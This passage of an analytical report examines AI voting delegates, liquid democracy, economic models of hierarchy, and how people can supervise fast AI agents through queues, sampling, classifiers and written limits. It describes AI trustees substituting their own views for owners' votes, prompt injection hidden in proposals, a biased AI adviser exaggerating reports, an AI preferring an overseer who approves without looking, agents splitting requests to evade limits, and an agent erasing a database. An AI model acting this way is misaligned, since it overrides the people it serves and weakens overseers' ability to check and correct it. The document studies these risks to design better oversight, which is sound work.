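A delegate can also fail by voting for what it thinks its owner ought to want. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) distinguishes predicting someone's vote from advising them how to vote. It gives a model people's policy preferences and priorities and asks which party each person should choose. A loyal supporter of one party might learn that another fits their views better, and their delegate would have to know which of the two to vote for.

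The politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment and would betray them by sacrificing it to their opinion. Political theorists call a representative who follows his own judgment a trustee. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared AI trustees with AI systems that only predicted a person's vote. They had four models vote on behalf of 100 fictional Americans. As trustees, the models estimated how each option would affect the person in the short and long term, weighted those effects, and voted for the option with the higher total.

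When long-term effects counted most, average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The models favoured more immigration when asked for their own view. Across all the disputed policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its own position 83% of the time when it acted as a trustee and 63% when it acted as a predictor. The largest shifts were among Republicans and people with low incomes.

Trustees also moved towards expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' own positions matched the experts' on all these questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the trustees reasoned well about each person or just voted for what they already believed. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether they would have approved of the votes cast for them.

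Burke's constituents could vote him out if they disagreed with his judgment, and he lost so much support in Bristol that he gave up the seat in 1780. The owner of an AI trustee needs to be able to dismiss it at least as easily, and to know how it has voted.

### AI votes in blockchain-based organisations

Some of the first experiments with AI voters involve decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO keeps its rules in software on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. DAOs can be used to test the software for AI delegates, but they reveal little about systems that give everyone an equal vote, because DAO members typically vote with tokens they can buy.

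Most of the evidence comes from proposals and simulations. In *DAO-AI* (2025), an AI agent's simulated votes matched the final decisions of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) about 93% of the time. However, DAO members approve most proposals that reach a vote, so an agent that always voted yes might do nearly as well. Matching the majority also doesn't show that an agent can represent a particular owner, who may be in the minority. The paper mentions proposals for personalised voting agents in Arbitrum, a large DAO, as a sign that communities are beginning to experiment.

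*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes going much further, in three steps. In the last step, AI agents representing different stakeholders score each proposal against weighted criteria, and the total decides the outcome without human oversight. According to the paper, this should make decisions fast and unbiased. They would probably be fast, but the one-sided errors in predicting American votes give reason to doubt that they would be unbiased.

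*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 academic papers and 20 industry projects on AI agents and blockchains. It found only isolated studies of AI in governance, and no unified approach to security that treats AI systems as participants. DAOs have therefore shown that AI agents can produce votes, but not yet that members can rely on them when a contested decision puts their money at risk.

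### Liquid democracy and its limits

Research on delegation among people gives a clearer idea of what could go wrong. Under liquid democracy, people can vote directly or give their vote to anyone they choose, who can then pass on that vote and any others they hold. People can choose one delegate for economic questions and another for health, and change their choices at any time. On the water board, members could give the hydrologist their votes on dam safety.

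Votes should then go to better-informed people and make decisions more accurate, but whether accuracy improves depends on the size of the group. Delegating a factual question to the AI system would make the nine people on the board more accurate, but it would make a group of 99 equally competent people about eight percentage points less accurate, because a vote among that many is already more reliable than the system.

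Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, proved that this problem is hard to avoid. In their model, one of two options is correct, and voters can delegate only to people they know who are more competent by at least a fixed amount. A delegation rule is local if each voter's decision depends only on whom they know and which of those people are sufficiently more competent. The rule's gain is the probability that the group is right with delegation minus the probability that it is right without it. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia ask for two properties:

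- **Positive gain:** there is a fixed amount γ > 0 such that, for every large enough number of voters, the rule gains at least γ in some network.
- **Do no harm:** for every ε > 0, the rule loses no more than ε in any network once the number of voters is large enough.

No local rule has both properties. For example, in a star-shaped network of 101 voters, the person at the centre might be right 80% of the time, while the others are each right two thirds of the time and know only that person. If everyone votes directly, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If everyone delegates to the centre, the group is right 80% of the time. Delegating is a sensible choice for each person, but none of them can see how many others are doing the same.

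Kahng and colleagues also found that, under mild assumptions, a central authority can achieve both properties by limiting how many votes one person may receive. Votes have become concentrated in practice in the German Pirate Party, which used liquid democracy. A linguistics professor there collected so many that *Der Spiegel* compared his vote to a decree. Later research found that the party's most powerful voters generally voted reasonably, but concentration is a risk even where nobody abuses it.

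Later work recovered much of the case for delegation by changing the assumptions. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) models people who can delegate to anyone, with some randomness in their choices. For three patterns of delegation, it proves that no voter is likely to collect more than a vanishing share of the votes as the group grows, and that probabilistic versions of both properties hold. In one pattern, people choose their delegates at random, but less competent people are more likely to delegate, so those who still vote are more competent on average. *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) shows that local rules can also beat direct voting in several kinds of network without a dominant centre, including networks where everyone knows everyone and networks where each person has a limited number of contacts.

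Real people may delegate too much for these results to help. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) reports two experiments in which liquid democracy did worse than majority voting. In the experiment where theory gave a precise prediction, participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. Abstaining was safer because it leaves the decision to everyone who votes rather than to one expert.

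Delegation also becomes riskier when new information arrives after people have chosen their delegates. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing delegates by their average competence can do harm in this situation. For example, suppose a safety audit is equally likely to be sound or misleading. Ordinary members are right 60% of the time in either case, while a large group of experts are each right 90% of the time after a sound audit and 40% after a misleading one. The experts' average is higher (65%). A very large group voting directly would almost always be right, but if all the ordinary members delegated to the experts, the decision would almost always be wrong after a misleading audit. The paper's most cautious rule lets people delegate only to someone who would be better in both cases.

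Personal AI delegates can recreate this problem even though each casts only one vote. If a million of them run on one model, the model can act as the centre of a star, and counting delegated votes won't reveal it. The danger depends on how much the delegates decide for themselves. Delegates that follow clear instructions pass on their owners' opinions. But if the owners have no opinion, or ask for a vote in their long-term interest, the model's own position may decide a million votes.

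An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding an instruction to AI systems in a proposal, since every delegate would read it. Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks on AI systems that write consensus statements, and found that reasoning made the models more resistant. *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2024) points out that liquid democracy among people also allows forms of bribery and control that direct voting does not.

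### Setting the terms of the mandate

The owner first has to choose which questions the delegate may vote on and how it should decide them. A farmer could let it follow official forecasts on whether a pump will fail, but require it to follow his own stated views on sharing water in a drought. If it has neither a good forecast nor a clear instruction, it should probably abstain and leave the decision to people who have a view, since a guess would add the model's opinion to the count.

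The delegate also needs a rule for when to ask its owner. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested AI systems that answered survey questions for crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. A system answered only if its confidence was above 75%, and otherwise passed the question to the worker. The systems answered 51% of the questions, and even these answers differed from the workers' own by almost one point on average on a seven-point scale.

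A delegate with the same threshold would send 49 of every 100 proposals back to its owner. An owner who can read one a day would need seven weeks to answer them. A more practical approach would be to fix the number of questions the owner answers each week and have the delegate choose those on which a mistake would matter most. Confidence is also a poor indicator of one-sided errors, as Claude's consistent answers about American voters show.

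An audit can catch those errors. The organisers could ask 800 randomly chosen owners to vote in secret, without seeing how their delegates voted, and compare the two sets of votes. In the example where supporters lose 10% of their votes, the audit would show that delegates understate support by about 5.2 points, give or take 1.5. Adding this to the delegates' 46.8% gives 52%, with a range of 50.5% to 53.5%, so the organisers would probably learn that the wrong side had won. The 800 votes alone would give a wider range, about 48.5% to 55.5%. The method works only if the owners who respond are typical of the rest, and the water board has too few members to use it.

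Owners should also be able to recall a delegate and to change any vote within a few days of the delegate casting it. The right to change votes is of little use to someone whose delegate votes thousands of times a day, unless the delegate lists the few votes its owner is most likely to dispute. Recall also doesn't reduce an owner's dependence on the company that provides the delegate, unless the owner can take their instructions to a competitor.

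Gudiño-Rosero sees competition among many models as a safeguard against manipulation, because people can switch. Variety gives less protection against errors that the models share. In all three elections, both Claude and Llama underestimated Democratic support among men and among people with at most a high school education, so switching between them would not have solved the problem. Limiting each developer's share of the delegates would reduce the damage that one dishonest company could do, but a practical limit could not protect a close vote. If 52% of people support a proposal, a company whose delegates vote for a representative 4% of the population could defeat it by secretly reversing the votes of the proposal's supporters in that group.

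## What theories of hierarchy assume about superiors and subordinates

The owner of an AI delegate can recall it. A superior has a similar right over a subordinate, and also gives orders and checks the results. Economic models of this relationship often assume unequal participants, and some assume that subordinates know things their superiors don't. But the models usually justify having a superior on the grounds that the superior knows more or can find out in time. Neither is certain when a person supervises an AI system.

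### Dividing the work

One reason for a hierarchy is that nobody can read everything. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Roy Radner (1993) treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many processors it used and how long it took to act on new information. In the basic case, all processors are alike, each takes in one item per period, and they can combine items in any grouping, as in adding figures or finding the best of several options.

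Suppose the water board's staff have to find the best of 64 bids for replacing a water main. Each person reads one bid a day and remembers the best so far, so one person would need 64 days. Eight people can read eight bids each in eight days. On the ninth day four of them each read a colleague's winning bid and compare it with their own, on the tenth day two of those four do the same, and on the eleventh day one person picks the overall winner. The work has the shape of a tree. When the number of bids *N* and the number of people *P* are both powers of two, with *P* no larger than *N*, the delay in days is

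*N*/*P* + log₂ *P*.

The delay is seven days with either 32 or 64 people. Adding people can't shorten it, because each round of comparisons at best halves the number of bids left.

The person at the top of this tree is just the last to read, and could swap places with anyone else. Positions are no longer interchangeable when the processors differ. An AI system that reads a bid in a minute finishes alone in 64 minutes, and 32 copies finish in seven. If a person then spends a day reading the bid the copies chose, that day makes up more than 99% of the delay, and the person, having read only one bid, can't tell whether another was better. Radner's reasoning still explains why copies divide work among themselves, as the Fermat team did, but it doesn't justify putting a person above them.

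Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, added that people absorb information faster when they specialise. Suppose the board receives ten reports each on floods, pumps and finance, and a generalist needs four hours to read a report while a specialist needs one. A single generalist would take 120 hours. Three specialists would take ten hours each, plus perhaps an hour for one to read the others' summaries. The paper showed that efficient networks are centralised and that people delegate only when overloaded. An AI system that reads any report in a minute would finish all thirty in half an hour, so it would have little reason to delegate to people. A person in charge of such systems would be overloaded almost at once.

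Delay can be a reason to let lower levels decide, even when superiors and subordinates are equally capable. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, count slow processing as a cost of large organisations because it crowds out recent information. Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, found that the best hierarchy is smaller when conditions change faster, but can be larger if lower levels make some of the decisions. The case for letting a fast subordinate act first in a flood therefore holds even if it isn't the better judge.

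### Approval in series and in parallel

A superior can also provide a second check. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two arrangements for screening projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone in the chain approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. If two screeners independently approve a project with probability *p* each, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

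*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) explains that a hierarchy's chance of approving a proposal is the product of its members' individual chances, even when those chances differ. With two screeners, the chance of approval is *p*₁*p*₂ if both must approve and 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) if either one's approval is enough. On the water board, a person approves 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, while the AI system approves 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones.

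| Whose approval a proposal needs | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two people | 36% | 16% |
| Either of two people | 84% | 64% |
| The AI system alone | 90% | 10% |
| Both the AI system and a person | 54% | 4% |
| Either the AI system or a person | 96% | 46% |
| The AI system and a person, with a second person breaking ties | 79% | 21% |

The last row is the tiebreaker procedure tested on medical and other decisions. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) places it in this tradition, as a way to balance the two kinds of error with fewer people than the committees earlier researchers had studied.

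Requiring a person's approval as well as the AI system's stops six more of every hundred bad proposals, but also blocks 36 more of every hundred good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, this is worthwhile only when accepting a bad one does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Emptying a reservoir by mistake might be that harmful, but choosing the wrong pipe supplier probably would not be. The order of the two checks doesn't affect which proposals pass, but if the AI system checks first, the person has to read only half the proposals.

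These figures hold only if the two judgments are independent, and a superior who has seen a subordinate's recommendation may not judge independently. If the person approves 95% of whatever the AI system passes, good or bad, the pair approves 85.5% of good proposals and 9.5% of bad ones, so the second check adds little except delay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's model to screeners with this kind of bias. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a related problem in human organisations, the authority gradient, where less experienced workers don't voice their doubts because the other person has much more standing. When the subordinate is an AI system, the superior may be the one who hesitates to voice doubts.

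### Passing hard problems upward

In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) explained hierarchy by differences in members' knowledge rather than assuming that members are alike. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to specialists. This saves the specialists' time when nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve a given problem.

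Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version with simple arithmetic. Each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and a person with knowledge *z* can solve any problem up to difficulty *z*. A worker therefore fails on a fraction 1 − *z* of problems. If each request for help takes up a fraction *h* of the specialist's time, one specialist can support

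*n* = 1/[*h*(1 − *z*)]

workers. Suppose the workers can solve 60% of problems, the specialist can solve 80%, and a request takes a quarter of a period. The specialist can then support ten workers, and together they solve eight problems per period. The same eleven people working separately would solve 6.8.

By the formula, a person who can solve 60% of problems could supervise 40 AI workers that can each solve 90%. But the workers pass up only problems with a difficulty above 0.9, which the person can't solve, so the referrals waste time. If one AI system instead supervises ten such people, their output rises from six problems per period to nine.

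Ide and Talamàs find the same pattern when firms choose their own structure. In their model all AI agents have the same knowledge, so a firm never uses them on both levels, because an AI superior could solve only what the AI workers had already solved. Human workers know at most as much as the AI, and human specialists know at least as much. Introducing AI moves some people up into specialist roles if it knows about as much as an ordinary worker, and moves some specialists down into routine work if it knows as much as a specialist. The evidence is still mostly anecdotal, such as a report that junior analysts in investment banks have less contact with senior partners now that AI does tasks that used to involve them.

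The model also assumes that human knowledge covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and that the AI's falls short of 1. So however good the AI becomes, some people know more, and it can pass them the problems it can't solve. An AI that knew more than everyone would have no one to pass those problems to.

Before that point, the same formula implies that workers who know more send fewer questions to the specialist. One specialist can then support more workers, but sees a smaller share of their work. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds that when AI tools greatly raise productivity, a firm does best to train its workers further, and each expert then supervises more of them.

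This reversal depends on ranking everyone on a single scale of knowledge. Real AI systems have uneven abilities. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) studies problems that require two kinds of knowledge, with AI better at one and people better at the other. Referring a problem to a person can then be worthwhile even if the AI solves more problems overall.

For example, suppose that out of 100 problems at a waterworks, the AI system and an engineer can both solve 10, only the AI can solve 40, only the engineer can solve 40, and neither can solve the last 10. Working alone, the engineer solves half of the problems. If the AI goes first, it passes on 50, and the engineer solves 40 of them, or 80%. The engineer's time is more valuable because the AI has removed 40 problems that the engineer would have tried and failed to solve.

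The engineer's success rate depends on which new problems the AI learns to solve. If it learns the 10 that neither could solve, the engineer can solve every problem it passes on. If it instead learns 30 of the 40 that only the engineer could solve, it passes on 20 and the engineer solves half of them. Ide and Talamàs add that when a person can build on the AI's partial solution, together they can solve problems that neither could alone. Improving the AI where it is weaker then only takes away work that people were doing successfully. A person is therefore useful above an AI system as long as they have some knowledge it lacks, even if it has more knowledge overall.

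### Formal and real authority

A superior who knows nothing useful still has the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called this right formal authority and distinguished it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Their examples include shareholders who have little control over their board, which top executives may dominate.

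In their model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and then chooses her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If she fails, the subordinate may still have succeeded, with probability *e*. He then proposes his own favourite, which is worth a fraction *α* of *B* to her on average, and she approves it because any choice of her own would be a guess. If learning costs her *g*(*E*), her expected gain is

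*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

The subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. The superior chooses *E* so that the marginal benefit of her effort, (1 − *αe*)*B*, equals its marginal cost. She therefore investigates less when the subordinate knows more or shares more of her aims.

To see how quickly control can pass to subordinates, suppose the superior's cost of effort is *BE*²/2, so that *E* = 1 − *αe*. If she has several subordinates, her cost depends on her total effort, which she divides equally among them.

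| Subordinates | *e* | *α* | Superior informs herself | Subordinate effectively decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 50% | 0.9 | 55% | 23% |
| One AI system | 95% | 0.9 | 15% | 81% |
| One AI system with more different aims | 95% | 0.5 | 53% | 45% |
| Ten copies of that system | 95% | 0.5 | 5% | 90% |

The superior keeps all her rights in these examples, and she is not being lazy. When she has one well-informed subordinate who shares most of her aims, approving its proposals is usually the best use of her time. The last row is more worrying because she approves nearly everything, even though the subordinates' choices are worth only half as much to her as her own would be.

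Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior investigates less and is more likely to approve without checking when the decision will soon lose its value. They mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

Aghion and Tirole's model was built for unequal participants, so it needs little change to include an AI subordinate, but the argument for handing over formal authority does change. They argued that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to find good projects. They also concluded that a well-run firm keeps its managers somewhat overloaded, since a busy manager can credibly promise not to interfere. An AI system doesn't need this encouragement if it investigates thoroughly whenever it is told to. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that designers could choose an agent's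 reward function so that it never shirks, which would make monitoring unnecessary. However, a diligent agent can still pursue the wrong aim. *Intelligent AI Delegation* accepts that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but warns that misalignment can still show up in undesirable ways.

A subordinate with its own aims may also prefer an ignorant superior. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate gains from helping the superior learn only if *β* is greater than *e*, where *β* is the fraction of its best outcome that it gets when the superior's favourite option goes ahead, and *e* is the probability that the subordinate finds the answer. If *β* is 0.7, a subordinate that finds the answer half the time wants an informed superior, while one that finds it 95% of the time would rather the superior approve without looking. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies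 this to an AI's incentive to tell people what they would need to know to use its off switch.

In the basic model, automatic approval makes sense only because the subordinate's preferred option is never worse for the superior than doing nothing. A water board can't assume this about an AI system's proposals. If the proposals are right 90% of the time and the board can't check them, it should approve one only when the loss from a mistake would be less than nine times the gain from a success. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior who knows little can still use her formal authority, by approving nothing until the subordinate gives her verifiable information that rules out the harmful option. The board might demand a calculation that its engineers can repeat, showing that a release won't flood the village. This works only if checking the calculation is much easier than choosing the release.

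Better AI can also make people pay less attention. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to an employer who has both a human worker and an AI system that shares the employer's aims. The AI finds the best project with probability *E*. When it has the final say, the worker's effort matters only if it fails, so the worker is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". In their simplest example the worker succeeds with probability 1 − *E*, and the employer's gain, as a fraction of *B*, is

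*E* + (1 − *E*)²*α*.

With *α* at 0.8, the employer gets 0.80 without AI and only 0.70 with an AI that succeeds half the time. The employer does better with an AI only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. The worker's effort falls as the AI improves, though it falls less if the worker keeps the final say. The exact figures depend on how strongly effort responds to incentives, which is assumed rather than measured. A supervisor checking an AI system that is nearly always right would be similarly tempted to put in less effort.

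Recent work describes the same loss of control without algebra. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on every decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a standard for research teams that a water board could also adopt. Under this standard, a person's approval is substantive only if that person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation. Otherwise the approval may become a formality, and the person may take the blame for results they could not control.

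### How much an informed subordinate reveals

A superior who can't investigate could simply ask. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much an informed adviser will tell someone whose aims are different. The adviser knows the truth and the listener doesn't, so the model already includes a very large inequality in knowledge. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the listener can't verify it but knows how their aims differ.

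Suppose the right amount of water to release is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The AI system has the exact figure, but its operator sells hydroelectric power, so the system always favors releasing *a* units more than the board would. If the board believed exact figures, the system would add *a* to each one, and the board would learn to subtract it. The board therefore can't trust exact reports, but it can trust a report of which of several ranges the right amount lies in, as long as the system never gains by naming a different range.

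The board responds to each report by releasing the amount in the middle of the reported range. At the boundary between two ranges, the system must be indifferent between their midpoints, so the amount it wants must lie halfway between them. This makes each range 4*a* units longer than the one below it. With *N* ranges, the extra lengths add up to 2*aN*(*N* − 1), which must be less than 100.

| Extra release the system wants | Most ranges it can credibly report |
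|---|---|
| 1 unit | 7 |
| 5 units | 3 |
| 10 units | 2 |
| 25 units or more | 1, which tells the board nothing |

When the system aims for 5 extra units, the ranges run from 0 to 13.3, from 13.3 to 46.7 and from 46.7 to 100. Its advice is least precise for large releases, where its incentive to exaggerate is strongest. The difference in aims limits the advice, and more accurate forecasting would not help because the system already has the exact answer.

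Listening to vague advice can be worse than letting the adviser decide. With three ranges, the board's releases typically miss the right amount by about 12.6 units (the root-mean-square error). If the board lets the system choose, every release is 5 units too large. In this example, delegating gives better results as long as the system's releases would be less than about 29 units too large. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that this advantage is quite general when the adviser's aims are close to the decision-maker's. So a board can have good reasons to give up formal authority as well as real authority, even to a system it knows is biased.

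That conclusion holds only if the difference in aims is small, known and stable. A board that has handed over the decision can't respond if the operator's interests change. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) also finds that a more informative algorithm can harm a decision-maker who relies on a human expert with different preferences.

The board can do better than Crawford and Sobel's listener if it can check some of what it hears. A downstream gauge measures how much water arrived and how high it rose, so the board can compare past advice with results and look for releases that are consistently too large. It could also buy its forecasts from a company that earns nothing from hydroelectric power.

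## Supervising subordinates who act faster than they can be checked

The water board's AI system answers in a minute, so ten copies running the board's pumps and valves can send 600 requests an hour. If an engineer has to approve each request and needs three minutes to do it, the engineer can review 20 an hour, or one in thirty.

### Half an hour in the queue

If 600 requests arrive each hour and all need approval from one engineer who can review 20 an hour, the backlog grows by 580 an hour. After one eight-hour day, the engineer would need another 29 working days to clear it. Checking every request as it arrives would take at least 30 engineers.

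The board could instead use a filter, a rule or program that decides which requests a person must see. Suppose it passes λ requests an hour to an engineer who can check μ. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and some checks take much longer than others, the average time from request to clearance is

1/(μ − λ) hours.

| Requests passed per hour | Average time to clearance | New requests in that time |
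|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 60 |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 120 |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 300 |
| 19 | 1 hour | 600 |
| 20 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

If every check took exactly three minutes, the average for 18 requests would fall to about 17 minutes, but it would still rise steeply as the engineer's spare time ran out. The filter therefore has little room for error. Those 18 requests are 3% of the total, and if the filter passed 3.5%, the engineer would never catch up.

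The engineer also works only one shift a day and can check 160 requests in that time, while copies working around the clock would refer 432 a day at this rate. For the engineer to keep up, the filter would have to pass on fewer than one request in 90.

Copies lose most of the speed that made them useful if they wait for the engineer to approve their actions, but if they carry on, they may take hundreds of further actions that depend on one the engineer is about to reject.

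### What reviewers do when they cannot keep up

Software companies met this problem early, because developers usually review each other's proposed code changes, called pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

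The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The last two columns below apply the study's percentages to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end.

| Type of review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By an AI system | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| By a person | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
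| By a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| By no person | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against faults that take months to appear or code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so a firm with older software might get different results.

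*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller effect in a broader comparison of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. The review rate for "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation, was already only about 50% before agentic tools came into use, and then fell below 30%.

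Reviewers can also approve requests without checking them properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding tool approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one request in a hundred were dangerous. Testing people on commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

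The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets usually resisted advice that contradicted them, but they had already given their own answers. Someone who receives a request for permission can agree without forming an opinion. The board might therefore get better reviews by asking the engineer to predict a safe release before seeing the one the AI system requests.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. They aimed to supervise efficiently rather than perfectly. Some found AI-written code hard to review and treated passing its tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Tests are quick, but they find only the faults that someone thought to test for.

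### Checking samples and escalating exceptions

An engineer who cannot check every request can check a random sample. A modest sample soon reveals common mistakes, as it does with the summaries in a large consultation.

Rare mistakes are different because each harmful request has only one chance in thirty of reaching the engineer, so on average 29 take effect before the engineer sees one. If the engineer recognises only 13.6% of the harmful requests that reach them, as Anthropic's testers did, about 220 take effect before the engineer blocks one. Tax inspectors can manage with few audits because the risk of a fine deters other taxpayers, but an AI system has no money to lose. The board could check large releases more often than small ones, as long as the system cannot tell which requests the engineer will check.

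Escalating unusual cases uses the engineer's time better than random checks do, if the filter can detect harmful requests. Suppose six of the 600 requests in an hour are harmful, and the filter refers five of them to the engineer along with 13 safe ones. The engineer sees far more harmful requests than random checks would find. But the sixth is among the 582 requests that the filter let through. The engineer has time to check only about two of those, so the chance of finding the harmful one is roughly one in 300.

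The filter is most likely to miss kinds of danger that its designers did not foresee. The engineer should therefore use any spare time to check requests that the filter classified as safe, even though most of them will be safe.

### Setting limits before the work starts

A person can also supervise by deciding in advance what the system may do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that reviewing individual actions defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, while reviewing overall patterns often reveals harm too late. They propose that the person write a "normative agenda" of rules, values and conditions for escalation, let the agent work within it, then inspect the results and revise the agenda.

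Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that answers dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she had to approve every reply, she would lose most of the benefit. She could instead forbid it to discuss unpublished work and tell it to refer certain messages to her. A human secretary would pick up much of this from colleagues and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent cannot do so reliably, so people need to write more of it down.

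People seem to give more attention to plans than to individual steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of requests for permission. Some of those users may have changed their minds, so the difference does not measure how many dangerous plans they caught. But it suggests that the engineer's three minutes are better spent on a plan for the whole morning than on one valve.

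Limits fail when they leave something out. If the board lets the system release up to one unit of water per request without approval, the system could make 600 requests and release 600 units in an hour without breaking the rule. People exploit such rules too, for example by splitting a large purchase into several small ones to avoid a tender. The board can add a limit on the daily total, but it will not think of every combination. Baum and colleagues also warn that an agent may misinterpret or break a rule, and that the person inspecting the results may miss this.

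### Putting AI reviewers under a person

A reviewer can look at all 600 requests if it works as fast as the subordinates. In Anthropic's experiment, an AI classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions went on. In August 2026 Anthropic made this kind of review the default on several of its plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

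This is strong evidence against having a person approve routine commands one at a time. But if six harmful requests arrive every hour, a reviewer that stops 89% of them still lets one through about every 90 minutes. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the workers may also share their errors, so it could miss a larger share of the workers' own mistakes than of the dangers in a test.

Adding more AI reviewers may not help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents were asked to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because even a perfect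 one would have to treat 27 of the 100 test patients, at an average cost of $1,445.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A board therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from how the model behaves alone.

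Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Each programmer in a team worked on one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice the missed patients and try to fix the problem. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The explanation also worked less well for the news task.

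Peer review among agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent that was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. A similar arrangement worked for teams writing consulting proposals with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command.

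The teams had no human supervisor, and all the models came from one company. Still, the result suggests that the engineer should have one AI reviewer test what all the valves and pumps do together, give it the power to change any request, and spend most of the available time checking that reviewer.

### Undoing actions and stopping work

When developers find a faulty change to their code late, they can often reverse it, but not always. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the company Replit that erased a database.

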